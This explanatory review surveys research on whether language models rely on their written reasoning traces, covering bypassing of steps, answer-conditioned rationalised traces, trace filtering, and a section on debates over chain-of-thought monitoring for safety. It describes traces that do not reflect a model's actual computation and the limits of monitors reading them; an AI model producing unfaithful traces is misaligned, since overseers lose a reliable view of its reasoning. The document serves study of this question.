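A model that followed every number it had written would have got all 377 right. Nearly all the other invalid traces were ones the program couldn't parse, so it is hard to say what following them would have produced. The 31.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model bypassed its steps, and it is compatible with no bypassing.

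These results come mainly from one training run. At 23 operations, a second run scored 47.3%, compared with 58.0% for the first. In both runs, about 68% of right answers had valid traces. Doubling the training length raised that share only to 71%.

Models trained on iGSM write only the steps they need, which Ye and colleagues had taken as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues also examined this behavior, training a new model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Changing the question had a smaller effect on the clean model. When asked only for the salivary glands, it sometimes also computed the organs, as the original question would have required. Every step in such a trace is valid, but the answer need not depend on all of them.

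### Swapped and shuffled traces

In the other experiments, Puduppully and colleagues deliberately damaged the training traces. For the swapped set, they paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace of a different problem. For the shuffled sets, they randomly reordered the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the later sentences intact. With two of the five sentences shuffled, the salt marsh trace would begin with jumbled names and numbers, then continue normally from "Define Manatee's Salivary Glands as Q".

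Each setting is named for the intended share of sentences to shuffle. Because the shuffling always ends at a sentence boundary, the 10% setting destroyed 21% of the tokens. Every trace in these sets is damaged, so the step error rate is always 100%, and only the amount of damage within each trace varies.

| Training traces | Tokens shuffled | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
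|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| "10%" shuffled | 21% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| "30%" shuffled | 29% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| "50%" shuffled | 45% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| "75%" shuffled | 61% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "100%" shuffled | 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | – | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
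| No trace | – | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. Scores near that level on long problems therefore show almost no ability. The scores close to 0% arose because the models trained on the most heavily shuffled data mostly failed to stop writing on the longest problems.

The swapped model scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% for a model that wrote no trace. Both scores are high because most of the problems were short, and both models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. At ten operations, the swapped model scored 37% and the no-trace model 58%. The swapped traces did not improve accuracy, as you would expect if the model computed its answers from the question alone.

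On the mazes, by contrast, swapped traces helped enormously. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer iGSM problems need more steps in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes changed only the layout of a fixed-size grid. They also cite Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), who replaced traces with meaningless filler tokens and lost little accuracy on a problem that splits into parallel parts. Extra tokens may help a model do more computation in parallel without helping it compute in sequence. If so, a task whose steps depend on each other is a better test of whether a model relies on the content of its written steps.

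The shuffled models' results are evidence of that reliance. At 15 operations, the "30%" model scored 74.9%, while the model with no trace scored 24.7%. If the "30%" model had bypassed its whole trace, it should have scored about the same as the no-trace model. None of its traces were valid, because each began with a jumble, but the model seems to have done most of the calculation in the readable part that followed.

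How much damage a model can tolerate may depend on how much it can compute without writing. Shuffling 10% of a 15-step trace scrambles about two steps, and the no-trace model could do four almost perfectly. The "10%" model could probably compute the scrambled values directly, or recover them from the shuffled text, before continuing in writing. Shuffling half of the trace scrambles seven or eight steps, and the no-trace model begins to make mistakes at that number. If this explanation is right, a model bypasses the damaged part and follows the rest. Nobody has tested this by changing a value in the readable part.

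### The dispute with the threshold view

Wang and colleagues found that small models trained on error-free arithmetic followed the written step, at least in the usual layout. Kambhampati's group found that error-free training doesn't guarantee valid traces. Both findings can be true, because a model may write a wrong step and then follow it. Puduppully and colleagues state that they didn't measure whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer.

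Part of the maze study even looks like support for a threshold. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 mazes with different shares of swapped logs. Multiplying their accuracy and validity figures gives the share of all test mazes that each model solved with and without a valid trace:

| Share of training traces swapped | Solved with a valid trace | Solved with an invalid trace | Total solved |
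|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54.9% | 9.8% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 11.6% | 61.8% |
| 75% | 18.2% | 41.8% | 60.0% |

Total accuracy hardly changed, but somewhere between 50% and 75% swapped traces, the model went from solving most of its mazes with a valid trace to solving most of them without one. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was higher again when every trace was swapped, and infer that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness.

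The table doesn't measure a critical error rate, however. A model trained on more swapped logs also writes more of them, so the change may come partly from what the model writes rather than how it uses it. Swapped logs are also easy to recognise, because they usually begin at the wrong start cell. A model could learn to follow logs that match its maze and bypass the others, which is harder when the only error is a single wrong number.

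A small category of maze errors is better evidence against the threshold view. In 8.2% of its outputs across all the test sets, the model trained on correct logs wrote a trace that obeyed every rule of A* but then gave a different path from the one the trace led to. The model may have bypassed the trace in some of these cases and made a mistake copying out a long path in others.

Intervening on the clean iGSM model would address the dispute directly. In the salt marsh problem, the tester could change A from 21 to 4 and let the model finish. If the model followed the new value, it would write Q = 4, then m = 4 + 18 = 22, then z = 4 × 22 = 19. If it bypassed the change, it would still answer 14. The problem generator records how each quantity depends on the others, so a program could compute the expected answer for thousands of such edits, at each problem length and for each kind of damaged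 training data.

### Replies from defenders of trace monitoring

Many safety researchers want to keep reading traces for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak argues that researchers overstate the problem of unfaithful traces by choosing tasks that a model can do without a trace. When a task is hard enough, he says, a transformer has to use readable text as working memory.

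The question-answering results fit Korbak's criticism well, since most of those students did better with no trace. The grade-school results also fit, since the swapped model managed short problems and failed at long ones. Puduppully and colleagues agree that this pattern is consistent with traces being necessary for hard problems, but add that a necessary trace can still be wrong. The maze results are harder for Korbak to explain, because the small model could solve few mazes without a trace, yet an irrelevant trace worked as well as a correct one. His argument would still hold if the swapped logs helped only during training, which is another reason to test that model without them.

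Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further than Korbak. He told Quanta Magazine that "the whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released with its proof on the unit distance problem. That release was a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help, so it can't show what the original trace was like. Bubeck also directed his specific criticisms at earlier work by Apple, and they don't address the experiments with swapped traces.

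Kambhampati and colleagues prefer that users or separate programs verify the solution itself. That works for a maze, where anyone can check the path, but checking a solution doesn't show whether the model had some other aim in producing it. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends monitoring traces as one layer of protection among several and calls for developers to publish tests of how well this monitoring works.

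A trace may also be useful for monitoring even if its derivation is invalid. A trace that adds A where it should add Q fails the iGSM check, but a reader can still see which numbers the model wrote down and combined. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can be useful with imperfect traces, but they warn about unfamiliar problems, because a monitor that proved reliable on 15-operation problems would be reading invalid traces more than half the time on 23-operation problems.

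## The view that how a trace was written matters more than whether it is correct

A correct trace can come from a model that worked out the answer or from one that already knew it. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this made a 16-point difference in a student model's accuracy on competition mathematics, although every training trace ended in the right answer. If they are right, a dataset's error rate is missing important information about its quality. But they measured accuracy and how early the answer appears in a trace, which don't show whether the student uses its written steps.

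### Rationalisation in STaR

Developers first showed models the answer so that the models could learn from problems they had failed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write its own training traces. They kept the traces that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. The problems the model failed yielded no traces to train on, so the researchers added a step they called rationalisation. They put the right answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for a trace that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

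Adding the answer-conditioned traces raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K. These traces covered only 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 0.5% of the GSM8K ones.

Some of the trained model's output connected a question to its answer without deriving anything. In one example, the question says a singer caught a foot on a wire and had "a small what?" The model wrote that the answer must be something that would make the singer stumble, and concluded "stumble".

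A more mathematical trace can have the same fault and still be entirely true. Suppose the question is how many divisors 360 has. A writer who knows the answer might open with "the answer should be 24", factor 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, multiply 4 × 3 × 2, and confirm 24. This trace would pass both a correctness filter and a line-by-line check. But next-token training on it teaches the student to write "24" before it has factored anything. On a new problem, the student isn't given the answer, so it can only guess and then write its steps.

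*From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about worked examples in prompts. A trace that produced an answer can look identical to one made up afterwards to fit it, so checking the answer can't distinguish them. The paper tests whether a trace's method also works on similar problems. The divisor trace would probably pass that test too, because its method is sound.

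### Changing only the prompt

To isolate the effect of answer-conditioning, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also included the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that led to it. They applied the same correctness filter to both sets of traces and kept the 935 problems with a correct answer under both prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, with identical settings.

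The scores are averages over three training runs. For the programming test, the writer received a reference solution instead of an answer, and the students trained on a separate set of 379 problems.

| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
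| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning. Compared with that baseline, training on answer-blind traces produced no measurable gain, and training on answer-conditioned traces lowered the score. The penalty was zero at the easiest level and about 20 points at the two hardest. Neither difference on the multiple-choice tests is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues think the penalty doesn't appear on those tests because the model selects an option instead of writing a derivation.

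Length doesn't explain the penalty. The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To control for this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart and trained another student, which scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

When Lee and colleagues copied STaR and showed the answer only for problems the model had failed, 45.8% of the training traces were answer-conditioned, and accuracy was 4.0 points lower than after training on the answer-blind traces alone. If the drop had been proportional to that share, it would have been about 7.4 points. They suggest that the problems solved only after seeing the answer also taught the student something new. That could help explain why rationalisation improved GPT-J, a much weaker model with more to learn. GPT-J's main gain was also on a multiple-choice test.

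Lee and colleagues held the correctness of the final answers constant but didn't measure how often the steps were wrong. A writer told to reach 24 might force a faulty calculation to come out at 24, so the answer-conditioned traces could contain more wrong steps. Those errors could account for some of the penalty.

### The instruction and the early answer

Seeing the answer mattered much less than the instruction to reason toward it. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the wording. When they told the writer to derive the answer first and state it only at the end, the penalty on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 to 4.3 points. Two neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points. The true penalty for the neutral versions may be nearer 2 points, because those students trained under a slightly different setup, in which an answer-blind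 student scored 96.2%.

Current prompts can contain both the harmful and the harmless wording. For example, the repair prompt in *Beyond the Answer* describes the supplied answer as "a checking hint, not evidence", but also instructs the teacher to derive that answer from the evidence.

To measure the instruction's effect, Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate as the share of traces that state the final answer in the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 47.4% for answer-conditioned traces, 36.0% with the derive-first instruction and 26.6% for answer-blind traces. A model that can't see the answer may still state it early if the problem is easy.

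They then split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. Because the early group might simply contain different problems, they also trained two control students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores:

| Training problems | Answer-conditioned traces | Answer-blind traces | Penalty (points) |
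|---|---|---|---|
| Those with early-answer traces | 64.2% | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| Those with late-answer traces | 86.2% | 94.8% | 8.6 |

The four scores put the difference between the two penalties at 21.2 points, but they come from one training run. The "difference-in-differences" of 16.9 in the paper's table is a better estimate because it averages three runs. In those runs, the late-answer student beat the early-answer student by 22.0, 13.2 and 18.0 points. Subtracting the 0.8-point gap between the control students leaves 21.2, 12.4 and 17.2, which average 16.9. The control gap itself appears to come from a single run.

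In a further test, Lee and colleagues deleted the one line that first stated the answer from each early-answer trace, typically about 1.4% of the text, and retrained. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering 83% of the loss.

This is better evidence for the view than the main result. The deleted line stated the right answer, so extra wrong steps can't account for most of the damage in these traces. But the test also complicates the explanation that the student does worse because it learns to justify a known conclusion. The same writer produced the rest of each trace while still able to see the answer, and that text did much less harm. The paper gives only one score for this test, and the early-answer students varied by 7.6 points between runs, so the exact share recovered is uncertain.

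### Habits in the student's own traces

The students learned to answer early. On the 387 test problems that both students and the original model solved, the answer-first rate was 45.2% for the answer-conditioned student and 35.8% for the answer-blind student. Part of this gap comes from length, because the answer-conditioned student wrote about 29% more text, and the first fifth of a longer trace contains more text. When the rate is measured over a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

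When the answer-conditioned student was wrong, its final answer appeared in the first fifth of the trace 74.2% of the time. The student seems to have made a bad guess early and kept it. It also gave no answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student.

Surprisingly, training on shorter traces led to longer ones. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) offers a possible reason. The more information the model writing the traces had about the answer, the shorter and more confident its reasoning became, with fewer expressions of uncertainty. A student model trained on such traces gets few examples of what to do when an approach fails.

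*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found similar damage with a different method. The student writes its own traces, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of a teacher given extra information. A teacher given only the final answer lowered average accuracy by 3.7 to 5.0 points and made responses 6% to 15% longer. A teacher given an unrelated problem with its solution did better.

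### Predicting the penalty

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment with seven more models, each trained on its own traces. They compared the penalty on MATH-500 with the rise in the answer-first rate when the writer could see the answer:

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
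| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The correlation is 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.99. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they evaluated the trained students. All four predictions were too low, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise, because both of its students collapsed to below 5% accuracy.

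A developer could use this measure to screen a teacher before paying for any training. Hiding the answer doesn't guarantee good results, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on its own answer-blind traces.

The damage also occurred across model families. A Qwen3-8B student had a penalty of 14.8 points when trained on answer-conditioned traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B and 10.2 points when trained on those from GLM-Z1-9B. Results for a smaller student were unstable. Three runs training Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-8B's traces gave penalties of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

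### Measuring dependence on the answer

The answer-first rate needs a short answer that a program can search for. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied chat questions, where the "answer" is a whole written response and the teacher has to invent reasoning that could have led to it. They measure a trace's dependence on that response in three ways:

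- **Lexical anchoring** is the overlap between the trace and distinctive words in the response.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much easier the trace's next token becomes to predict once a model sees the response.
- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much easier the response becomes to predict once a model has read the trace.

Trajectory anchoring is an average over the tokens of the trace:

$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,R_{[:t]})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{[:t]})\big)\Big]$$

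Q is the question, A is the response, R with subscript [:t] is the trace up to token t, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A score near zero means that knowing the response hardly helps predict the trace. Peng and colleagues calculate the difference at five points in each trace.

Peng and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the writer not to reveal the response, along with a stronger version that threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". In their own method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), the writer first lists tagged steps that name each operation but not its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then expands the list into a full trace. The writer can see the response throughout. A second version, SSR-D, uses a teacher they fine-tuned to write this way.

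The anchoring scores below are for traces that Qwen3-4B generated. They range from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less dependence. The benchmark scores are for Qwen3-8B students trained on 100,000 traces that a much larger teacher generated.

| How the teacher wrote | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard (chat) | MultiChallenge (long chats) | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
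| Plain instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told not to reveal | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Threatened | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | – | – | – | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Forbidding the writer to reveal the response slightly reduced the overlap in wording but made the trace more predictable from the response. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear. They hypothesize that the model has to keep checking against the response to avoid it, but they leave tests of the model's internal activity to future work. The effect was much smaller with Qwen3-8B, where trajectory anchoring rose from 49.6 to 50.8 at most. An earlier measure had seemed to show the same effect, but most of it disappeared when they recalibrated, and they dropped that measure.

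For the students, both prohibitions helped a little on ArenaHard but hurt on MultiChallenge. SSR beat the plain instruction on every test in the table, and SSR-D did better still, although its specially trained teacher gave it an advantage.

A sound derivation should make its answer easier to predict, so a trace that a student could usefully follow ought to have some probabilistic anchoring. Low anchoring is therefore not always good, and a trace with no anchoring would be useless for working out the answer.

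These results also qualify Lee and colleagues' advice to hide the answer. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, answer-blind traces gave a score of 45.2, plain answer-conditioned traces 44.0 and SSR traces 48.2. Showing the answer lowered the score by only about one point, and SSR's planned traces more than made up for the loss.

On GPQA-Diamond, however, Qwen3-8B fell from 58.1% before training to 49.5% after training on the plain answer-conditioned traces. This casts some doubt on whether multiple-choice tests are exempt. Lee and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9% on the same test, so their setup may have hidden a loss. But Peng and colleagues trained no answer-blind student for comparison, so training on chat questions could explain both this drop and the one on AIME 2025, from 70.0% to 33.3%.

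### Early answers and bypassing

Lee and colleagues make a good case that error rate is an incomplete measure of data quality. The claim that how a trace was written matters more than whether it is correct is harder to support. Their 16-point penalty for showing the answer is larger than the 3 points that Li and colleagues' student lost from training on wrong-answer traces, but the two studies used different models and tests. It was also only a point or two when the instruction was neutral.

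Neither Lee's nor Peng's group altered a student's written steps, so their results don't measure causal reliance. An early answer is compatible with several ways of reaching the final one. Suppose a student opens with "the answer should be 24", works through the factors of 360, and ends with 24. A tester could change the opening number to 30, or separately change the last multiplication so that it gives 36:

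| How the student gets its final answer | Opening changed to 30 | Last step changed to give 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the opening line | 30 | 24 |
| Follows the derivation | 24 | 36 |
| Works directly from the question | 24 | 24 |

All three students would have the same answer-first rate.

Answer-first traces seem likely to encourage bypassing. Their opening line trains the student to go straight from question to answer, which is what bypassing requires. The final answer is then easy to copy from that line, and Wang and colleagues found that small models prefer the easier rule. A student that did this would depend on one line of its trace and not use the derivation.

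Zelikman and colleagues saw something like this when they left some hints in the training prompts. One question asked where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", the official answer. It had apparently learned to rely on the hint over its own reasoning. Lee and colleagues' students, however, had no hints to copy at test time.

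Other findings suggest that an early answer doesn't prove a model bypasses its trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the models had often settled on an answer without it. But on an anachronism-spotting task, a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers, so a model can have an answer ready and still change it because of the written text. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer doesn't change it, but that training on more of this text improves performance.

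*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested teachers by replacing the right answer in their prompt with a wrong one. Teachers that normally saw the right answer followed the wrong one four to five times as often as teachers steered by a learned prompt. This shows that the teacher's output depends on the answer it sees, but it does not show that the student relies on its own trace.

Lee and colleagues have released both sets of 935 traces, so other researchers could retrain the two students and edit their written steps. If these edits changed the answer-conditioned student's answer less often than the other student's, that would be evidence that answer-conditioning causes bypassing as well as lower accuracy.

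## Whether filtering out wrong traces helps

Developers who worry about wrong steps usually filter their data, but the views described so far imply different results. If bypassing begins above a critical error rate, cleaner data should make models use their steps again. If models tolerate most local errors, removing those errors should change little. If the way a trace was written matters most, an error filter will miss the harmful traces. Filtering experiments have produced mixed results for accuracy, and they provide little evidence about whether models trained on filtered data rely on their steps.

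### What an answer check keeps

The most common filter checks only the final answer. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which a fully trained teacher model writes new solutions to a set of problems and developers keep the correct ones. A program checks mathematics solutions by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and checks code by running tests.

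Suppose that 20 of every 100 sampled traces contain a wrong step, that 30% of those 20 still reach the right answer, and that all the others do. The filter keeps 80 + 6 = 86 traces, and 6 of the 86, or 7%, contain a wrong step. If e is the share of traces with a wrong step and s is the share of those that reach the right answer anyway, the share left after filtering is

$$\frac{e\,s}{1-e+e\,s}$$

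With s fixed at 30%, the filter does much worse on problems where mistakes are common:

| Traces with a wrong step before filtering | Traces kept per 100 | Kept traces with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.5 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 86 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 65 | 23.1% |
| 80% | 44 | 54.5% |

The filter also shifts the dataset toward easier problems. If the sampled traces were split evenly between problems like those in the top row and problems like those in the bottom row, filtering would reduce the hard problems' share from 50% to 31%.

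*EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flawed trace that an answer check would keep. In the problem, Jerry takes two antacids with 0.1 grams of zinc each and x smaller ones with 0.15 grams each, for a total of 0.65 grams. The trace counts only one of the larger antacids, gets x = 3.67, and rounds down to 3 because Jerry can't take a fraction of an antacid. The correct calculation also gives 3.

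*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the kind of trace that the check discards. In the trace, a misread graph scale doubles every distance. All the later lines use the doubled distances correctly, so the final answer is an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of the correct 32.

The error in the graph trace propagates, which favours following. An answer check tends to remove such traces and keep those with local errors. In the example of 100 traces, 14 follow a wrong step to a wrong answer, and up to 6 give a right answer that conflicts with their own steps. Before filtering, the evidence would favour following by 14 to 6. Filtering would remove the 14 and keep the 6, so the training data would push the student harder toward bypassing even though the step error rate would fall from 20% to 7%.

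That is the worst case, because some of the six will be coincidences like the antacid problem, where the answer does come from the written steps. Puduppully and colleagues found that coincidences explained nearly all the cases they could trace in their generated problems.

Even on the threshold view, an answer check may not remove enough errors. If 1% of questions are corrupted and 7% of traces contain local errors, a model that can answer directly still does better by bypassing its written steps. If 20% of traces were flawed before the check, it would bring the step error rate below 1% only when fewer than about 4% of those flawed traces reached the right answer.

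Answer checks also reject sound traces when the reference answer is wrong or the checking program misreads the trace's answer. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics traces that had failed an answer check. It attributed 2,599 of the failures (71%) to one of these two causes rather than to the reasoning.

### Filters that examine the steps

A stricter filter uses a language model or a process reward model to check each step, and drops any trace with a step marked wrong. False alarms can make it discard many good traces. In Jiang and colleagues' audit, the language model flagged steps about seven times as often as the clinical expert did, so a filter based on it could reject most of a dataset.

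People misjudge steps too. In another example from Li, Wang and colleagues, three people mark the days when they can't attend a meeting. The trace miscounts the absences on three of the five days but still picks the right day. The researchers object that it counted absences instead of attendance, although that method is valid, and they don't mention the miscounts in their analysis.

Their filter avoids judging steps directly. It tests whether each part of a trace helps another model reach the answer:

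1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the trace, and the researchers find the tokens where its uncertainty (entropy) about the next token is highest. They expect the reasoning to branch at these points.
2. They use some of these points to cut the trace into five segments. Regions with more uncertain tokens get more cuts, and a simple rule keeps the cuts spread out.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sees the question and the first segment and tries to finish the solution eight times. It repeats this with the first two segments, then three, then four. The last segment stays hidden because it may contain the answer.
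4. If â with subscript k is the success rate after k segments, they keep the trace only if

$$\hat a_1 \le \hat a_2 \le \hat a_3 \le \hat a_4$$

This filter can catch a wrong step in a trace with a right answer if the step misleads the smaller model. The trace still passes if the smaller model can ignore the error.

Eight attempts also give a noisy success rate. If the smaller model solved a problem half the time regardless of how much of the trace it had read, the trace would pass about 11% of the time. Even if its true success rate rose from 50% to 65%, 80% and 95% as it read more, the trace would pass only about 59% of the time. If the smaller model always solved the problem, the trace would pass every time. The filter therefore probably favours easy problems. The researchers also set aside problems that the smaller model never solved.

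Some methods select traces that fit the student, which addresses a different concern, that students learn poorly from solutions they would be unlikely to write themselves. GRAPE compares several correct traces for a problem and keeps the one with the highest average token probability under the student. Tiwari and colleagues instead use probabilities already recorded during the teacher's training, because teachers and students often assign high probability to the same traces.

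Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, have a teacher write several corrections to a student's failed attempt. They discard corrections with a wrong final answer and score the rest by

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(w_t \mid \text{question},\ \text{opening},\ w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in the first eight sentences of the correction, the opening is the correct start of the student's attempt, and P is the probability the student assigns to each token. The score covers only these sentences because later ones are easier to predict once the solution is correct again.

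These scores measure how likely the student is to write a step, not whether the step is true or whether the student would use it. A false step in a familiar style could score higher than a true one in an unfamiliar style, and the answer check is the only safeguard against that.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that students learned less from solutions saved throughout the teacher's reinforcement learning than from new ones the teacher wrote after training. They suggest that the early solutions, even correct ones, may lack reasoning habits that the teacher learned later. Checking answers can't reveal that difference, which fits the view that how a trace was written matters.

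### Accuracy after filtering

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that best controls for dataset size, as part of *OpenThoughts*, a project to build open training sets for reasoning models. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions with DeepSeek-R1, applied one filter at a time, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining answers. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on a random half of the 63,200 answers.

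| Filter | Mathematics | Average over mathematics, code and science |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 65.6% | 41.9% |
| Random half | 64.8% | 41.6% |
| Keep the shortest answers | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Remove answers not in English | 63.1% | 41.1% |
| Keep answers that a GPT model verified | 61.4% | 40.0% |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 64.5% | 38.0% |

The student trained on verified answers scored 3.4 points lower in mathematics than the one trained on the random half, a gap of more than twice its standard error. The verifier may have rejected hard problems more often. In the same project, choosing questions that drew longer responses improved the mathematics dataset, and choosing harder questions improved the code dataset. The best filter for science kept the longest answers, so length can matter too. The random half controls for dataset size but not for difficulty or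 length, so the result doesn't show that wrong steps are harmless.

Guha and colleagues had checked answers for an earlier dataset but did not use this filter for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains models on questions with images, also dropped further filtering after filters for difficulty and length both lowered performance.

Li, Wang and colleagues got better results with their entropy-based filter. They fine-tuned two models on two large mathematics datasets, keeping 344,000 of 395,000 traces from MetaMathQA and 480,000 of 859,000 from NuminaMath. The scores are averages over six tests:

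| Dataset | Student | All traces | Entropy-based filter | Same filter with random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| MetaMathQA | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| NuminaMath | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.9% | 46.1% | 40.7% |

The filtered students did better with less data, so dataset size can't explain the gain. An easier mix of problems probably can't explain it either. The version with random cuts used the same success-rate test, which should also favour easy problems, and kept a similar number of traces, but produced almost no gain.

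The improvement is less certain on MetaMathQA, where more than half of it comes from a 7.5-point gain on AMC23. That test has only 40 problems, so the gain amounts to three more correct answers. The comparison also doesn't include a random subset of the same size, and the scores don't establish whether the kept traces had fewer wrong steps or were just easier to learn from.

### Training on traces with wrong answers

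Another way to test answer checks is to train on the traces they would reject. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several student models, training on the wrong-answer traces led to 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy reached with the right-answer traces, and 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model.

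The wrong-answer set was 16% larger and weighted toward harder problems. A problem that the teacher solved 15 times out of 16 contributed fifteen traces to the correct-answer set and one to the wrong-answer set. Either difference could have offset some of the damage from errors.

The students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base originally solved 13.1% of the training problems. After training on wrong answers to those same problems, it solved 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. If it had learned to map each question directly to its training answer, it should have got worse. This is only weak evidence that it followed its steps, though, because a problem's wrong answers may have varied too much for it to learn such a mapping.

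Yu, Liang and colleagues also added wrong-answer traces to small sets of right-answer ones. With 512 right-answer traces, adding five times as many wrong-answer traces raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank when they started with more right-answer traces. They trained every student for 15 passes over its data, so making the dataset six times as large also meant about six times as much training. The result shows that wrong-answer traces are better than no extra traces, but it doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. In Yu, Wang and Wang's experiments, adding wrong-answer traces helped only when most of their steps were valid.

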